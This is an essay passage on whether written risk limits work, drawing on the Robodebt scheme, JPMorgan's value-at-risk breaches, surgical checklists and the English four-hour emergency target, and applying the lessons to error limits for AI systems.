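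Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office had only yearly figures. From 2015 the scheme divided the yearly figure by 26 and compared the result with what the person had declared. Suppose a cook earned A$2,600 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then lost the job and correctly declared no income for the other 16. The average would be A$1,000 a fortnight, so the cook would appear to have hidden A$16,000 of income while on benefits. If the cook could not find the old payslips, the department could treat the average as fact and demand repayment.

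The method was unlawful, because an average does not prove what anyone earned in a particular fortnight. The government collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 people, according to the Federal Court judgment that approved a settlement in 2021. The Commission heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advise that averaging may not be consistent with the law. | The proposal that goes to Cabinet in 2015 leaves this out. |
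| Early 2017 | Newspapers report many false debts, and the Ombudsman investigates. | Officials mislead the Ombudsman, and the scheme continues with clearer letters. |
| From March 2017 | A tribunal member, Terry Carney, rules that averaging alone cannot prove a debt. | The department does not appeal, and does not change its practice. |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm reaches the same view in draft advice. | Officials never ask for a final version. |
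| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that the debts are unlawful. | The government stops relying on averaging alone in November. |

A limit agreed in advance might have helped. In early 2017 ministers accepted that about one in five people who received a first letter turned out to owe nothing, and argued that this showed the system was working. Nobody had set a rate that would count as failure, so ministers could have made the same argument if the figure had been one in three.

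A limit would probably not have been enough, though. The government's budget counted on savings of more than A$1 billion, and people who left legal advice out of a Cabinet proposal could also have left out a breach of the limit. The scheme lacked someone who could shut it down and was not responsible for the savings, and a rule requiring that person to halt it if there was serious doubt about its legality. The Commission recommended an independent body to monitor and audit the government's automated decisions.

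### Paperwork or judgement?

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Risk Management of Nothing* (2009) that the idea of risk appetite was partly to blame for failures in the 2008 crisis. The idea treats an organisation as a thermostat, with managers comparing current risk against a fixed setting. In Power's view, an organisation has no such setting, and the risks it takes emerge from continual argument between people with different values and incentives. A system built around a fixed appetite produces evidence for auditors, mainly records that staff followed a process, and neglects dangers that arise between firms.

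Evidence from surgery gives some support to the worry that written rules produce paperwork without changing practice. When eight hospitals around the world introduced a safety checklist for operations, Haynes and colleagues (2009) found that deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%. Ontario then told all its hospitals to use one. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 of them, nearly all reporting that staff completed the checklist, and found no significant fall in deaths. The first study had no separate control group, so it may have exaggerated the benefit. But the difference could also be because many Ontario teams ticked the boxes without changing how they worked.

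Norman Marks, a former chief audit executive, calls risk appetite a flawed concept that many firms are nevertheless required to use. His main objection is that no board can define in advance every risk its staff might take, especially as conditions change. A manager facing a choice that a risk appetite statement doesn't mention gets no help from it. Marks adds that auditors should check whether the people taking risks have useful, current guidance, as well as whether staff complied. Those people include managers who take too little risk, such as those at a lender that refuses too many good applicants.

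A third criticism is that people try to keep a number within its limit and neglect the harm it is meant to measure. In January 2012 a trading unit of JPMorgan Chase breached its limit on value at risk, an estimate of how much it could lose on a bad day. The bank then adopted a new model that cut the unit's figure from $132 million to $66 million overnight, and the traders later enlarged their positions. A Senate inquiry found that the unit had breached its various limits more than 330 times in four months. Managers treated a breach as a reason to question the limit. The unit lost about $6 billion.

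Defenders can answer each of these points, with varying success. The Financial Stability Board argues that a shared framework lets a board and its managers compare risks and know how far managers may go. Marks's objection is strong against a statement that covers a whole company, but much weaker against one that covers a single AI system. A loan model makes one kind of decision 100,000 times a year, and a board can list most of the ways those decisions go wrong. The objection is strong again for agents, which can take actions nobody anticipated.

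The reply to Power is that setting a limit can start the argument he wants. Directors who have to decide whether a bad loan is as serious as six wrongful refusals or twelve must discuss their values. This works only if they do argue, because a board that just approves a figure from a consultant's template produces the paperwork that Power describes.

The best answer to the third criticism comes from English emergency departments, which had to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all patients within four hours. An unusual share of patients left in the last few minutes before the deadline, and doctors admitted some people to wards who might otherwise have gone home, so staff were plainly adjusting their decisions to meet the target. Yet *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) estimates that the target cut the affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and their deaths by 14%.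 The exact figures are uncertain because the study had no group of hospitals without the target, and instead inferred what would have happened without it from patients whose waits it was unlikely to affect.

That is good evidence that a written limit can change behaviour and reduce harm even when people game it. The four-hour target had advantages that most AI limits lack. Hospitals could measure every wait on the day, the results were public, and managers' careers could depend on them. A lender's limit on wrongful refusals is private, and checking it takes a year and relies on a sample, so the target's success doesn't show that such a limit would work.

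The evidence therefore suggests that written limits can change what organisations do, but that writing one is not enough. It does not show how much a limit on an AI system's errors reduces harm. A board could find out whether its own limits have any effect by asking auditors to check what staff did differently within a month of each of the last ten breaches. If the usual response was a new measurement method, a higher limit or a note in the minutes, the limits are not working.
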